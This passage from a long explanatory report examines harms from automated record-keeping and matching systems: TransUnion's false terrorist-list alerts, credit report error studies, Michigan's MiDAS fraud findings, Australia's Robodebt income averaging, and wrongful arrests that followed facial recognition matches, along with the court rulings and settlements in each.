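The ruling reduces what a record keeper must pay for wrong flags that no one outside the company has seen. At the rate the appeals court had approved, about $4,921 a person, the claims over inaccurate alerts fell from $40 million to about $9.1 million. TransUnion would owe the other 6,332 people nothing in federal court, although its procedure had been just as careless for them and they differed only in when they applied for credit.

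An agency still has a reason to act early, because it cannot predict whose report a lender will request next. If a wrong alert has a 23% chance of being sent out and costs $4,921 when it is, its expected cost is about $1,100, far more than the cost of comparing two birth dates. The true figure is lower, because this calculation assumes that the people affected sue and can prove recklessness, but the agency still has some incentive to act.

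The greater damage may be to the disclosure rules. Consumers can dispute an alert before a lender sees it only if the agency tells them about it and explains how to object. Under the ruling, a consumer who receives a confusing letter must show that the confusion caused harm, and someone who never learns of the alert is unlikely to sue. Consumers also can't easily seek an order to fix the file instead of damages, because many federal courts have held that the Act does not let private plaintiffs obtain one.

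Plaintiffs might also sue in state courts, because the constitutional limit applies only to federal courts. Greenberg Traurig expected more class actions in states without a similar rule, so a company could face claims in one state that it would not face in another. Ramirez's own case did not resolve these questions because the parties settled in 2022.

### How often credit reports are wrong

Congress required an error-rate audit of credit reports, but not of warrant records. It told the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports and to report every two years from 2004. For the study published in the FTC's December 2012 report to Congress, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their credit reports from all three big agencies with a trained helper and disputed any errors that might affect their credit scores. The FTC had FICO, a credit-scoring company, recalculate the scores, and compared the reports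 from before and after the disputes.

According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the study, 26% of participants found at least one potentially important error, and 5% had errors that could have led to worse terms on loans or insurance. About one in five had at least one report corrected. Critics and the industry could both cite the study because of the gap between these figures. Most errors made little difference to a score, but 5% of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be about 10 million people.

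The study was a much better way to find errors than counting complaints, because someone helped each participant look for them. But people are less likely to dispute a mistake in their favour, and an agency may correct an entry only because it cannot verify it. An audit of consumers' own copies of their reports would also miss any alert that the agency shows only to lenders, as TransUnion did until July 2011.

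Newer figures are less reliable. In 2024 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked more than 4,000 volunteers to check their credit reports. Of these volunteers, 44% reported at least one error and 27% reported a serious one. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody followed each dispute to its outcome, so these results do not show that accuracy has declined since 2012.

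Reports on prospective tenants have similar problems, partly because eviction records often contain little more than a name and an address. In October 2023 TransUnion and its rental screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million to settle federal allegations, including that they had poor procedures for keeping eviction records accurate. Landlords, like car dealers, can choose another applicant, and a rejected applicant may have found somewhere else to live before a correction arrives.

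Regulators became more important after the Supreme Court's ruling because they can act without proving that each consumer suffered a concrete harm. In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act alongside the FTC, issued an advisory opinion that matching people by name alone is not a reasonable procedure. The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or overturn the *Cortez* ruling, so a credit reporting agency that ignores birth dates can still lose in court if it sends the resulting alert to a lender.

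## Automated fraud and debt findings in Michigan and Australia

TransUnion sold its alerts to lenders, who decided what to do about them. In Michigan and Australia, benefits agencies raised the flags themselves and then used them to take money from people. Each agency both kept the records and relied on them, so it could hardly argue that somebody else's records had misled it.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared the wages employers reported with what people said when they claimed benefits. The agency's own calculations created some of the mismatches. According to a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency spread a person's quarterly income evenly over every week of the quarter, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing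 in some of them. A cook who worked in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in February and March would therefore seem to have been working throughout the quarter.

### How silence became fraud

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG* describes how a mismatch became a fraud finding:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14.
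2. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
3. MiDAS issued notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the agency intercepted their tax refunds and then, if necessary, took money from their wages.

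Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent. Judge David Lawson, who wrote the opinion, called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed the agency's decision trees.

The questionnaires often arrived long after people had stopped claiming. Patti Jo Cahoo received her last benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, when she had little reason to look there, and a year later it found her guilty of fraud because she had not replied. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails, which was careless but is not evidence of fraud.

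Protesting a demand did not always stop collection. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman objected on time to a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits all along.

### What the reversals measured

In 2016 the agency rechecked 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff involvement. It reversed 20,965 of them (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The positive predictive value of those findings was about 7%. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in all, and the agency started with those that no employee had worked on, so the 93% reversal rate cannot be generalized to the rest.

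The agency then reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had originally decided the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

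About 70% of the findings across both groups were wrong. If the first row includes all 22,427 cases from 2016, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the other cases in that row. The well-known 93% figure would then be higher than the rate for automated findings as a whole.

These percentages also do not show how many people had been entitled to their money. In most of the reversals, the agency concluded that people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction matters because, according to Cahoo, the penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment.

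The agency reversed some fraud findings only because it could not prove them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been working while they claimed benefits.

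Even findings that an investigator had handled were correct only 56% of the time. The computer's findings were correct 15% of the time, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff who decided cases used the same decision trees as the software, and many evidently accepted the averaged wages, repeating the computer's inference instead of looking for corroboration.

The agency was a party to every appeal against its fraud findings, so it could have seen the problem earlier by counting how often it lost. According to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*, a state audit found that computer-made fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. Appealed cases are not a representative sample, but the result was close to what the reviews later found.

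Michigan also had a financial reason not to check its fraud findings. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Unlike a warrant clerk, who gains nothing from a false arrest, Michigan collected up to four times the disputed benefits when it wrongly found fraud.

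### What Michigan paid

An earlier federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended when the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds did not compensate people for going without their money, so Bauserman also sued for damages.

Bauserman's case reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the justices held that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took someone's property, not from the day it issued the finding. His claim was therefore in time, but because he had sued in September 2015, people who had first lost money before March that year were too late.

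In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. They do not have to prove that the official who harmed them was following a policy. The state is therefore vicariously liable, as New South Wales is for its police. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts could allow damages in some cases, and thought the plaintiffs failed it. The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial.

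The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people would share the money and that their lawyer, Michael Pitt, expected all of them to recover more than they had lost. Many of the 49,910 people covered by the agency's review would not have qualified for damages, but the six-month limit excluded others who had also suffered real losses.

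In a later class action, people said the agency had ordered them to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests and appeals, much as it had with Bauserman. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund to settle the case, and a court approved the final settlement in 2025.

### Officials and contractors

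Cahoo and four others sued individual officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. In 2019, at an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court denied the officials qualified immunity. It reasoned that any reasonable official would have known not to take people's property without notice and a hearing, and that using a computer to do it made no difference.

Four years later the same court granted immunity to the last two officials, the former agency director Sharon Moffett-Massey and the policy chief Stephen Geskey. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. The agency had accused them after their benefits ended, so none had lost benefits they were still receiving, and it had taken their money months or years later. The judges found no precedent that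 clearly condemned the agency's forms in those circumstances, and did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The delay had made the notices easy to miss, but it also helped the officials because it gave the plaintiffs time to appeal.

The contractors had no qualified immunity, so they argued that the state had made all the decisions. SAS, a software company, left the case in 2020 after Lawson found that its product had played no part in the plaintiffs' injuries. Of the other two contractors, FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had helped write the specification and managed the project.

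CSG's advice was mixed. It recommended spreading income when better evidence was missing, and told the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but the agency did not adopt this recommendation. Even that plan would have encouraged examiners to accept the system's decisions, because they would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed.

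In his *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Judge Lawson held that a jury could find both companies responsible. The agency made the final decisions, but it was foreseeable that a client would follow the advice of the expert it had hired. He thought FAST's position was stronger because it may have had little control over the rules it coded, but FAST had promised a system that would comply with the law.

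FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson replied that this defence protects private parties who rely on the law in force at the time. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint "representatives" to examine claims, and software is not a representative. On this reasoning, a supplier cannot reasonably rely on a customer's order to do something the law forbids.

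No jury applied the ruling because the plaintiffs settled. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that the four settled for $180,000 and that FAST's lawyers said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company was not responsible for any harm. Gilman, in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud detection in public benefits, argues that vendors profit from these systems but are largely unaccountable to the people the systems affect. The outcome in Michigan fits that description fairly well, though Lawson's opinion gives future plaintiffs an argument.

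### A year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australia's national government made a similar mistake with averages, over a longer period and on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme now known as Robodebt compared the annual incomes in tax records with the fortnightly incomes people had reported while receiving benefits. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the Department of Human Services divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

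Suppose Daniel earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses his job and receives benefits from January to June. His simplified benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in that fortnight. He reports his income correctly.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What Daniel earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the average implies he earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
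| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on his real earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the average | A$50 | A$50 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid him A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights from January, or A$5,850 in total, although he owes nothing. This error is systematic, so it doesn't cancel out over many people. People claim benefits when they earn less than usual, so averaging tends to add income to the fortnights in which they had little or none.

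Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch would usually ask the employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, which could mean finding payslips from a job several years earlier. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the recipient had to show that it did not. Someone who had moved house or whose employer had closed might be unable to do so.

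### The concession and two settlements

Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court after the government took her tax refund to put toward it. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish the debt, and the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The concession undermined hundreds of thousands of other debts, although there was no contested judgment.

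A class action followed. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the rest and pay A$112 million in compensation. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He thought senior officials should have seen that many recipients do not have steady incomes. But he said this was different from knowing that the scheme was unlawful, which he thought would have been hard to prove.

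The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, then obtained much more evidence about what officials knew. The class action's lawyers went back to court, and in September 2025 the government announced that it would pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The second payment was more than four times the first, and the main thing that had changed was the evidence of what officials knew, although a settlement is not a finding of fault and other considerations may have affected the amount. The refunds had never depended on that evidence, because an official's sincere belief in a debt does not make it valid.

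### When good faith ended

In Australia the warnings began before the scheme did. Holmes reported in July 2023, and her findings, together with the court record, give this sequence:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation | Cabinet received a proposal indicating that no new legislation was needed |
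| 2017 | Members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals set aside debts based on averages | The government did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| 2018 | An outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful | Officials left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | Two months later, the government stopped relying on averages alone |

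The government's response to the tribunal decisions is the hardest to excuse. In several of these decisions, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, explained that an average could not prove a debt and that the recipient did not have to disprove one. If the government thought he was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. Instead, it quietly accepted each decision for the recipient concerned and kept using the method on everyone else.

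Officials had some arguments on their side. Staff had occasionally used averages before 2015, and an internal legal opinion in 2017 gave some support for using them as a last resort. Many of the people who sent the letters had never seen any contrary advice and probably believed the debts were real. But if the law looks only at the person who sends the letter, an institution can keep its good faith by not passing on its lawyers' advice. Konneh's lawyers raised the same problem about the New South Wales police.

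In Michigan the decisive warnings came later, and the agency responded better at first. Geskey testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees, but the record does not show whether he told Moffett-Massey or her predecessor. When staff warned Moffett-Massey that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, she had the agency switch off automated fraud findings in August 2015. The next month, a Labor Department official told her by email that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

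But the agency kept collecting on its existing findings. It took tax refunds and wages from Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, until July 2016, almost a year after the shutdown. On 4 January 2017, less than three weeks after Michigan Public reported the 93% reversal rate, the agency asked a bankruptcy court not to release Cahoo from her debt. It reconsidered her case a month later. The agency might claim good faith for the findings it made before the staff warnings, but that is much harder to claim for collecting on unchecked old findings after it had stopped trusting the system that made them. In the terms of *Herring*, that looks more like systemic negligence than an isolated lapse.

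Mendyk's case also shows why canceling every finding would not have been the right response. She accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly, though she said it was a mistake, and later signed a court settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to repay $6,793.70. The agency could have suspended collection while it checked the findings, as it eventually agreed to do in *Zynda*.

Few individuals have faced consequences in either place. Michigan reassigned Moffett-Massey to "special projects" in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). In Australia, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It said the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*), but it opened an investigation in April 2025.

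The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began.

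Both findings concern misleading others about the scheme, not designing it badly or keeping it running. Cabinet and the Ombudsman could each have stopped Robodebt, but they needed accurate information from officials to do so. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of its evidence came from admissions and statements made during its own investigation, which prosecutors cannot use in a criminal trial.

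## Arrests based on wrong facial recognition matches

American police have used facial recognition software, which infers identity from a photograph, to arrest people who were somewhere else at the time of the crime or who clearly weren't the person on film. Since August 2025, federal judges in Michigan, Nevada and Kentucky have ruled in suits against the officers responsible. One officer won outright, one won in part, and one must keep defending the case.

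### How a search turns up innocent people

Police usually start with a probe image, a picture of someone they cannot name, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a long list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for every photograph in a database called the gallery, which may hold arrest or driving licence photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software then lists candidates, either everyone who scores above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest scorers.

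A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner makes one comparison, while a search of 10 million photographs makes 10 million, any of which can be wrong. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, the search will produce about ten matches to innocent people. If the culprit's photograph is among those searched and the software finds it, he will be one of about eleven candidates. If his photograph isn't there, all of the roughly ten candidates will be innocent.

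More generally, let *N* be the size of the gallery, *f* the false-match rate for one comparison, *g* the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and *s* the chance that the search finds him if he is. Over many searches,

share of candidates who are correct = *gs* / (*gs* + *Nf*).

If there is an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery of 10 million, and a 90% chance of finding him if he is, about 4% of candidates are correct. In a gallery of 100,000, with the same software and the same even chance, about 82% would be correct. Police like large galleries because they are more likely to include the culprit, but large galleries also include more people who look like him. Clear photographs and better software can greatly reduce *f*, while a grainy still of someone in a hat increases it.

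The top candidate is usually more likely than the others to be the culprit, but the search cannot find a culprit whose photo is not in the gallery. Software that always returns the ten highest-scoring candidates will return ten people even when none of them had anything to do with the crime.

Agencies that set a threshold have to trade off missing culprits against listing innocent people. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) compares this with medical screening, where many false alarms may be acceptable in a test for an infectious disease because professionals then examine each patient. Accepting many false matches could also make sense for police who treat candidates as people to investigate, but it is dangerous if the next step is an arrest.

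### Why a 93% score is not a 93% chance

Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) describes a case in which the search returned a "93 percent match". A similarity score measures how alike two images are, on a scale chosen by the software's maker, but many people would read this one as a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same man. Two men in the gallery could both score 93%, yet they could not both be 93% likely to be the culprit. A man's score would also stay the same if police learned that he had been in prison on the day of the crime.

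Turning a score into a probability also requires knowing how much more often such a score occurs when the photographs show the same person than when they don't, and how likely this person was to be the culprit before the search. Suppose 90% of pairs showing the same person score at least 93%, compared with one in a million pairs showing different people. A score that high is then 900,000 times more common when the person is the same. But if nothing else distinguishes this man from 10 million others in the gallery, the odds that he was the culprit were one to 10 million before the search. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.09 to 1, or a probability of about 8%.

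If police had already narrowed the suspects to ten men for reasons unrelated to their looks, the same score would be close to proof. So a match can be much stronger evidence against someone whom other evidence already implicates than against someone whom the facial recognition search picked out.

### Why a line-up may not correct the error

After a facial recognition search, police often put the candidate's photograph among several others and ask a witness to the crime to choose. The witness's choice is weaker corroboration than it seems, because the software selected the candidate for his resemblance to the culprit and the witness is also judging resemblance. If the software selected an innocent man who looks like the culprit, the witness is likely to choose him too.

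These invented figures illustrate how much difference this makes. Suppose a lead has a 10% chance of being right, and a witness shown six photographs picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is among them. An innocent suspect whom police found another way, such as through a similar car, should look no more like the culprit than the other five do, so the witness might pick him 10% of the time. An innocent lookalike from a face search stands out more, so the witness might pick him 50% of the time.

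| How police found the suspect | Chance he is the culprit before the line-up | After the witness picks him |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to his face | 10% | 40% |
| Face search | 10% | about 12% |

In the second case, a confident witness adds almost no evidence, although a magistrate reading the warrant request might think the identification settled the matter. The lineup would be fairer if the other places went to people who scored nearly as highly in the facial recognition search, but one of them might be the culprit.

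James White, then Detroit's police chief, publicly conceded that police can "taint the photo lineup" by including the person who most resembles the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several people arrested after false matches, later made the same point to a Michigan court in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), written in support of Porcha Woodruff.

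### A detective who had a line-up and a warrant

The facts of *Woodruff v. Oliver* come from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). In January 2023 a Detroit man reported that a gunman had taken his car shortly after he dropped off a woman he had just met. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver got stills of her from the station's cameras and asked for a facial recognition search.

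The search produced 73 candidates, and an investigator, Nathan Howell, narrowed them to one, Woodruff. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The court record contained no explanation of how Howell eliminated the other 72. The woman in the stills wore a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The ACLU alleged that the gallery held only Michigan arrest photographs, in which case she might not have been in it.

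The victim then picked Woodruff from six photographs and said he had spent several hours with the woman. Another detective had prepared the line-up, using a police photograph of Woodruff from 2015 rather than the one the search had found. Oliver requested a warrant the following day. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it in turn.

Police also had a lead that did not come from the software. They had arrested a man driving the stolen car, who recognised the woman in an image and said she was a Facebook friend called Trinidad. The victim had given the same name. Trinidad could have been an alias, but the name gave police a reason to check the man's Facebook friends before arresting someone called Porcha.

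When officers brought Woodruff in on 16 February, Oliver saw immediately that they had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Oliver told her superior, tried to reach prosecutors, and told the magistrate at that day's hearing. Oliver testified that she could not simply disregard a valid warrant. Police released Woodruff that evening and she went to hospital with contractions, but the charges remained for another 19 days, longer than the 14 days between the face search and the arrest.

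Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver on every claim in August 2025, without a trial. A warrant that looks valid and has a magistrate's approval normally gives an officer a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. To overcome it, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had lied in the warrant request or left something out, that she did so deliberately or recklessly, and that the warrant depended on it. Her lawyers listed three omissions:

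- The line-up photograph was eight years old. Oliver had not chosen it, and nothing showed that she knew its age.
- Woodruff's police record mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none on the woman in the footage. Levy thought leaving this out might have been negligent, but not reckless, because a tattoo could be small, faded or covered.
- Woodruff was pregnant. Oliver did not know this when she wrote the request.

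Woodruff's lawyers also argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have exposed the mistake. Levy found that an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence had no legal duty to investigate further. As with the Kansas traffic stop, this rule favours an officer who knows less. Oliver, for example, had to explain the tattoo only because she had read Woodruff's record.

The ruling did not decide whether the face search had tainted the line-up. The ACLU argued that it had, and that the two together therefore did not amount to probable cause. Levy indicated that she found the ACLU's points about the technology compelling, but she did not decide the argument because Woodruff's lawyers had expressly declined to make it. She added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case from which Oliver would have known not to rely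 on such a search.

Nobody tested what the city knew, either, because Detroit had left the case by agreement in November 2024. Its previous police chief, James Craig, had said at a public meeting in 2020 that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He was explaining why staff had to review the results, but a department that believed this also had good reason to check how its staff chose one name from 73 and what its detectives did with that name.

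### A "100% match" at a casino

Jason Killinger, a lorry driver for UPS, stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, on 17 September 2023. The casino's software reported a 100% match between Killinger and a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Reno police officer Richard Jager arrested Killinger for trespassing.

Killinger says he offered Jager several identity documents, a UPS pay stub and a vehicle registration in his own name. In body camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Jager considers whether Killinger has a "doppelgänger" but decides that the two men are one person with "two different IDs with two different names". Killinger also says Jager accused him of getting a fake licence from a friend at the state licensing office. If so, Jager treated evidence against the match as evidence of a more elaborate crime, and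 no document Killinger could produce would have helped. His fingerprints cleared him after about half a day in detention.

Besides the match, Jager had his own comparison of Killinger's face with the photographs. That comparison has the same weakness as a line-up, except that Jager already knew the software's result.

In late March 2026 Judge Miranda Du held that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest, but Killinger can still pursue other claims against Jager, including fabrication of evidence, malicious prosecution and excessive force. Du also allowed Killinger to add the city of Reno as a defendant. The casino had already settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum.

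The city is in the case largely because of Jager's testimony. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he testified that officers customarily accepted facial recognition matches from reputable businesses as a way to identify people. He has since attended training on the technology and said he would not make the same decision again.

This testimony helps explain how an officer can be immune while his employer faces a claim. Cities do not have qualified immunity, and they can be liable for the kind of custom an officer describes when he says that everyone did it this way. The immunity ruling does not block the claim against the city, because an arrest can be unconstitutional even if no earlier case made that clear to the officer. Killinger still has to prove that the custom existed, that the arrest violated his rights, and that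 the custom caused the violation.

### A match with allegedly nothing behind it

Police in Florence, Kentucky, suspected Alain Vizcay Osorio of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He says Kilmer relied on a face match alone, even though department policy allowed matches only as investigative leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

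On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so Meredith has not found that the match was Kilmer's only evidence. If it turns out that Kilmer had other evidence, such as a witness or a link to the bank account, he can ask for immunity again.

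Kilmer had a warrant, as Oliver did. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no magistrate would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. The alleged fault therefore lies partly in what Kilmer told the magistrate. An officer who describes the search candidly, rather than writing only that he has identified the suspect, gives the magistrate a chance to refuse the warrant.

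### Whether the rulings conflict

| | *Woodruff v. Oliver* | *Killinger v. Jager* | *Osorio v. Kilmer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the match | The victim's choice from a line-up | The officer's own comparison of photographs | None, according to the plaintiff |
| Department's practice | A match and a line-up could support a warrant | Accept matches from reputable businesses, according to the officer | Treat a match only as a lead, according to the plaintiff |
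| Stage of the case | Judgment without trial, after both sides gathered evidence | Continuing, after the officer testified | Motion to dismiss |
| Result for the officer | Won on every claim | Immune for the arrest, other claims continue | No immunity at this stage |

Most of the difference comes from the facts and from what the lawyers argued. Levy and Meredith both asked whether the officer had left something important out of the warrant request. Woodruff's lawyers complained about a photograph, a tattoo and a pregnancy, while Osorio's complaint was about the identification itself. If Woodruff's lawyers had argued that the magistrate needed to know how one name out of 73 was chosen for a face covered by a hat, Levy would at least have had to answer the question Meredith answered.

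The rulings are harder to reconcile on qualified immunity. Michigan and Kentucky belong to the same federal appeals circuit, so the same precedents bind both judges. Levy saw none that would have warned Oliver about relying on facial recognition. Meredith evidently thought existing law was clear enough to warn Kilmer. The arrests were a year or two apart, which may matter a little, but the larger difference seems to be how each judge described the right. No earlier case had established a right not to be arrested because of a face search and a tainted line-up, but the right not to be arrested without corroboration, on a warrant request that hides how weak the evidence is, long predates the software.

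Meredith's version is more favorable to the first people harmed by a new technology, but it may not satisfy the Supreme Court's test in *Zorn v. Linton*. An officer can appeal a refusal of immunity before trial. Levy made her remark in a footnote about an issue she did not have to decide, so it is not binding, and the appeals court could adopt either approach.

Department policy also affects who bears the fault. Reno's alleged custom of trusting matches helps Jager and exposes the city to liability. Florence's alleged rule against it helps the city and hurts Kilmer, who can hardly say that his employer told him a match was enough. Breaking a department's rule doesn't by itself violate the Constitution. A city can protect itself by writing a cautious policy, even if it seldom checks whether its detectives follow it, unless a plaintiff can prove that ignoring the policy had become the custom.

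### Detroit's rules after Robert Williams

Many police departments say that a match is only a lead, but this rule doesn't specify what else an officer needs to find before making an arrest. Detroit police also called the match to Woodruff a "lead". Oliver followed it up with a line-up, which resulted in a warrant for the wrong woman.

An earlier Detroit case had the same flaw. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a poorly lit security image had produced an old driving licence photograph of him. Police had then shown a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the footage but not seen the theft itself. When she chose Williams, she was repeating the software's comparison with much the same material. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

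Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, Donald Bussa (ACLU, *First Amended Complaint*, 2024). They settled in June 2024. Detroit paid $300,000 and accepted restrictions that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or put someone in a line-up after a search unless independent and reliable evidence also links that person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher rate of false matches for people of colour, and to review the cases since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain arrest warrants.

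The restriction on line-ups is the most useful, because it does not count a second judgment about the same face as corroboration. Under these rules, police should not have shown the victim Woodruff's photograph without other evidence against her, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint, a purchase or a connection to another suspect. The name Trinidad would have been a reason for the Detroit police to stop.

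The review of past cases can find warrants that lacked independent evidence, but the total would not be an error rate. Some of the people in those cases will have been guilty, and some wrong matches will have had other evidence behind them. No results appear to be public.

Settlements bind only the parties, but states can set broader limits by law. According to ID Tech, a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants statewide. Such laws could give officers elsewhere the clear warning that Levy thought Oliver had lacked.

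### What the police told the judge in Ohio

Like the cancelled-warrant cases, *State v. Tolbert* is a criminal case about whether prosecutors can use evidence. After a killing on a Cleveland street in February 2024, police found convenience store footage of someone who seemed to match the suspect. A state intelligence group ran the image through Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from the internet. The search pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police hid their reliance on the software when they applied for a warrant to search a home.

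A trial judge excluded the evidence from the search, including a gun that prosecutors believed was the murder weapon, and the prosecution appealed. The dispute has lasted into a second year. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) filed a brief on 27 April 2026 in an appeal opened that year, and no decision in that appeal appears to have been published.

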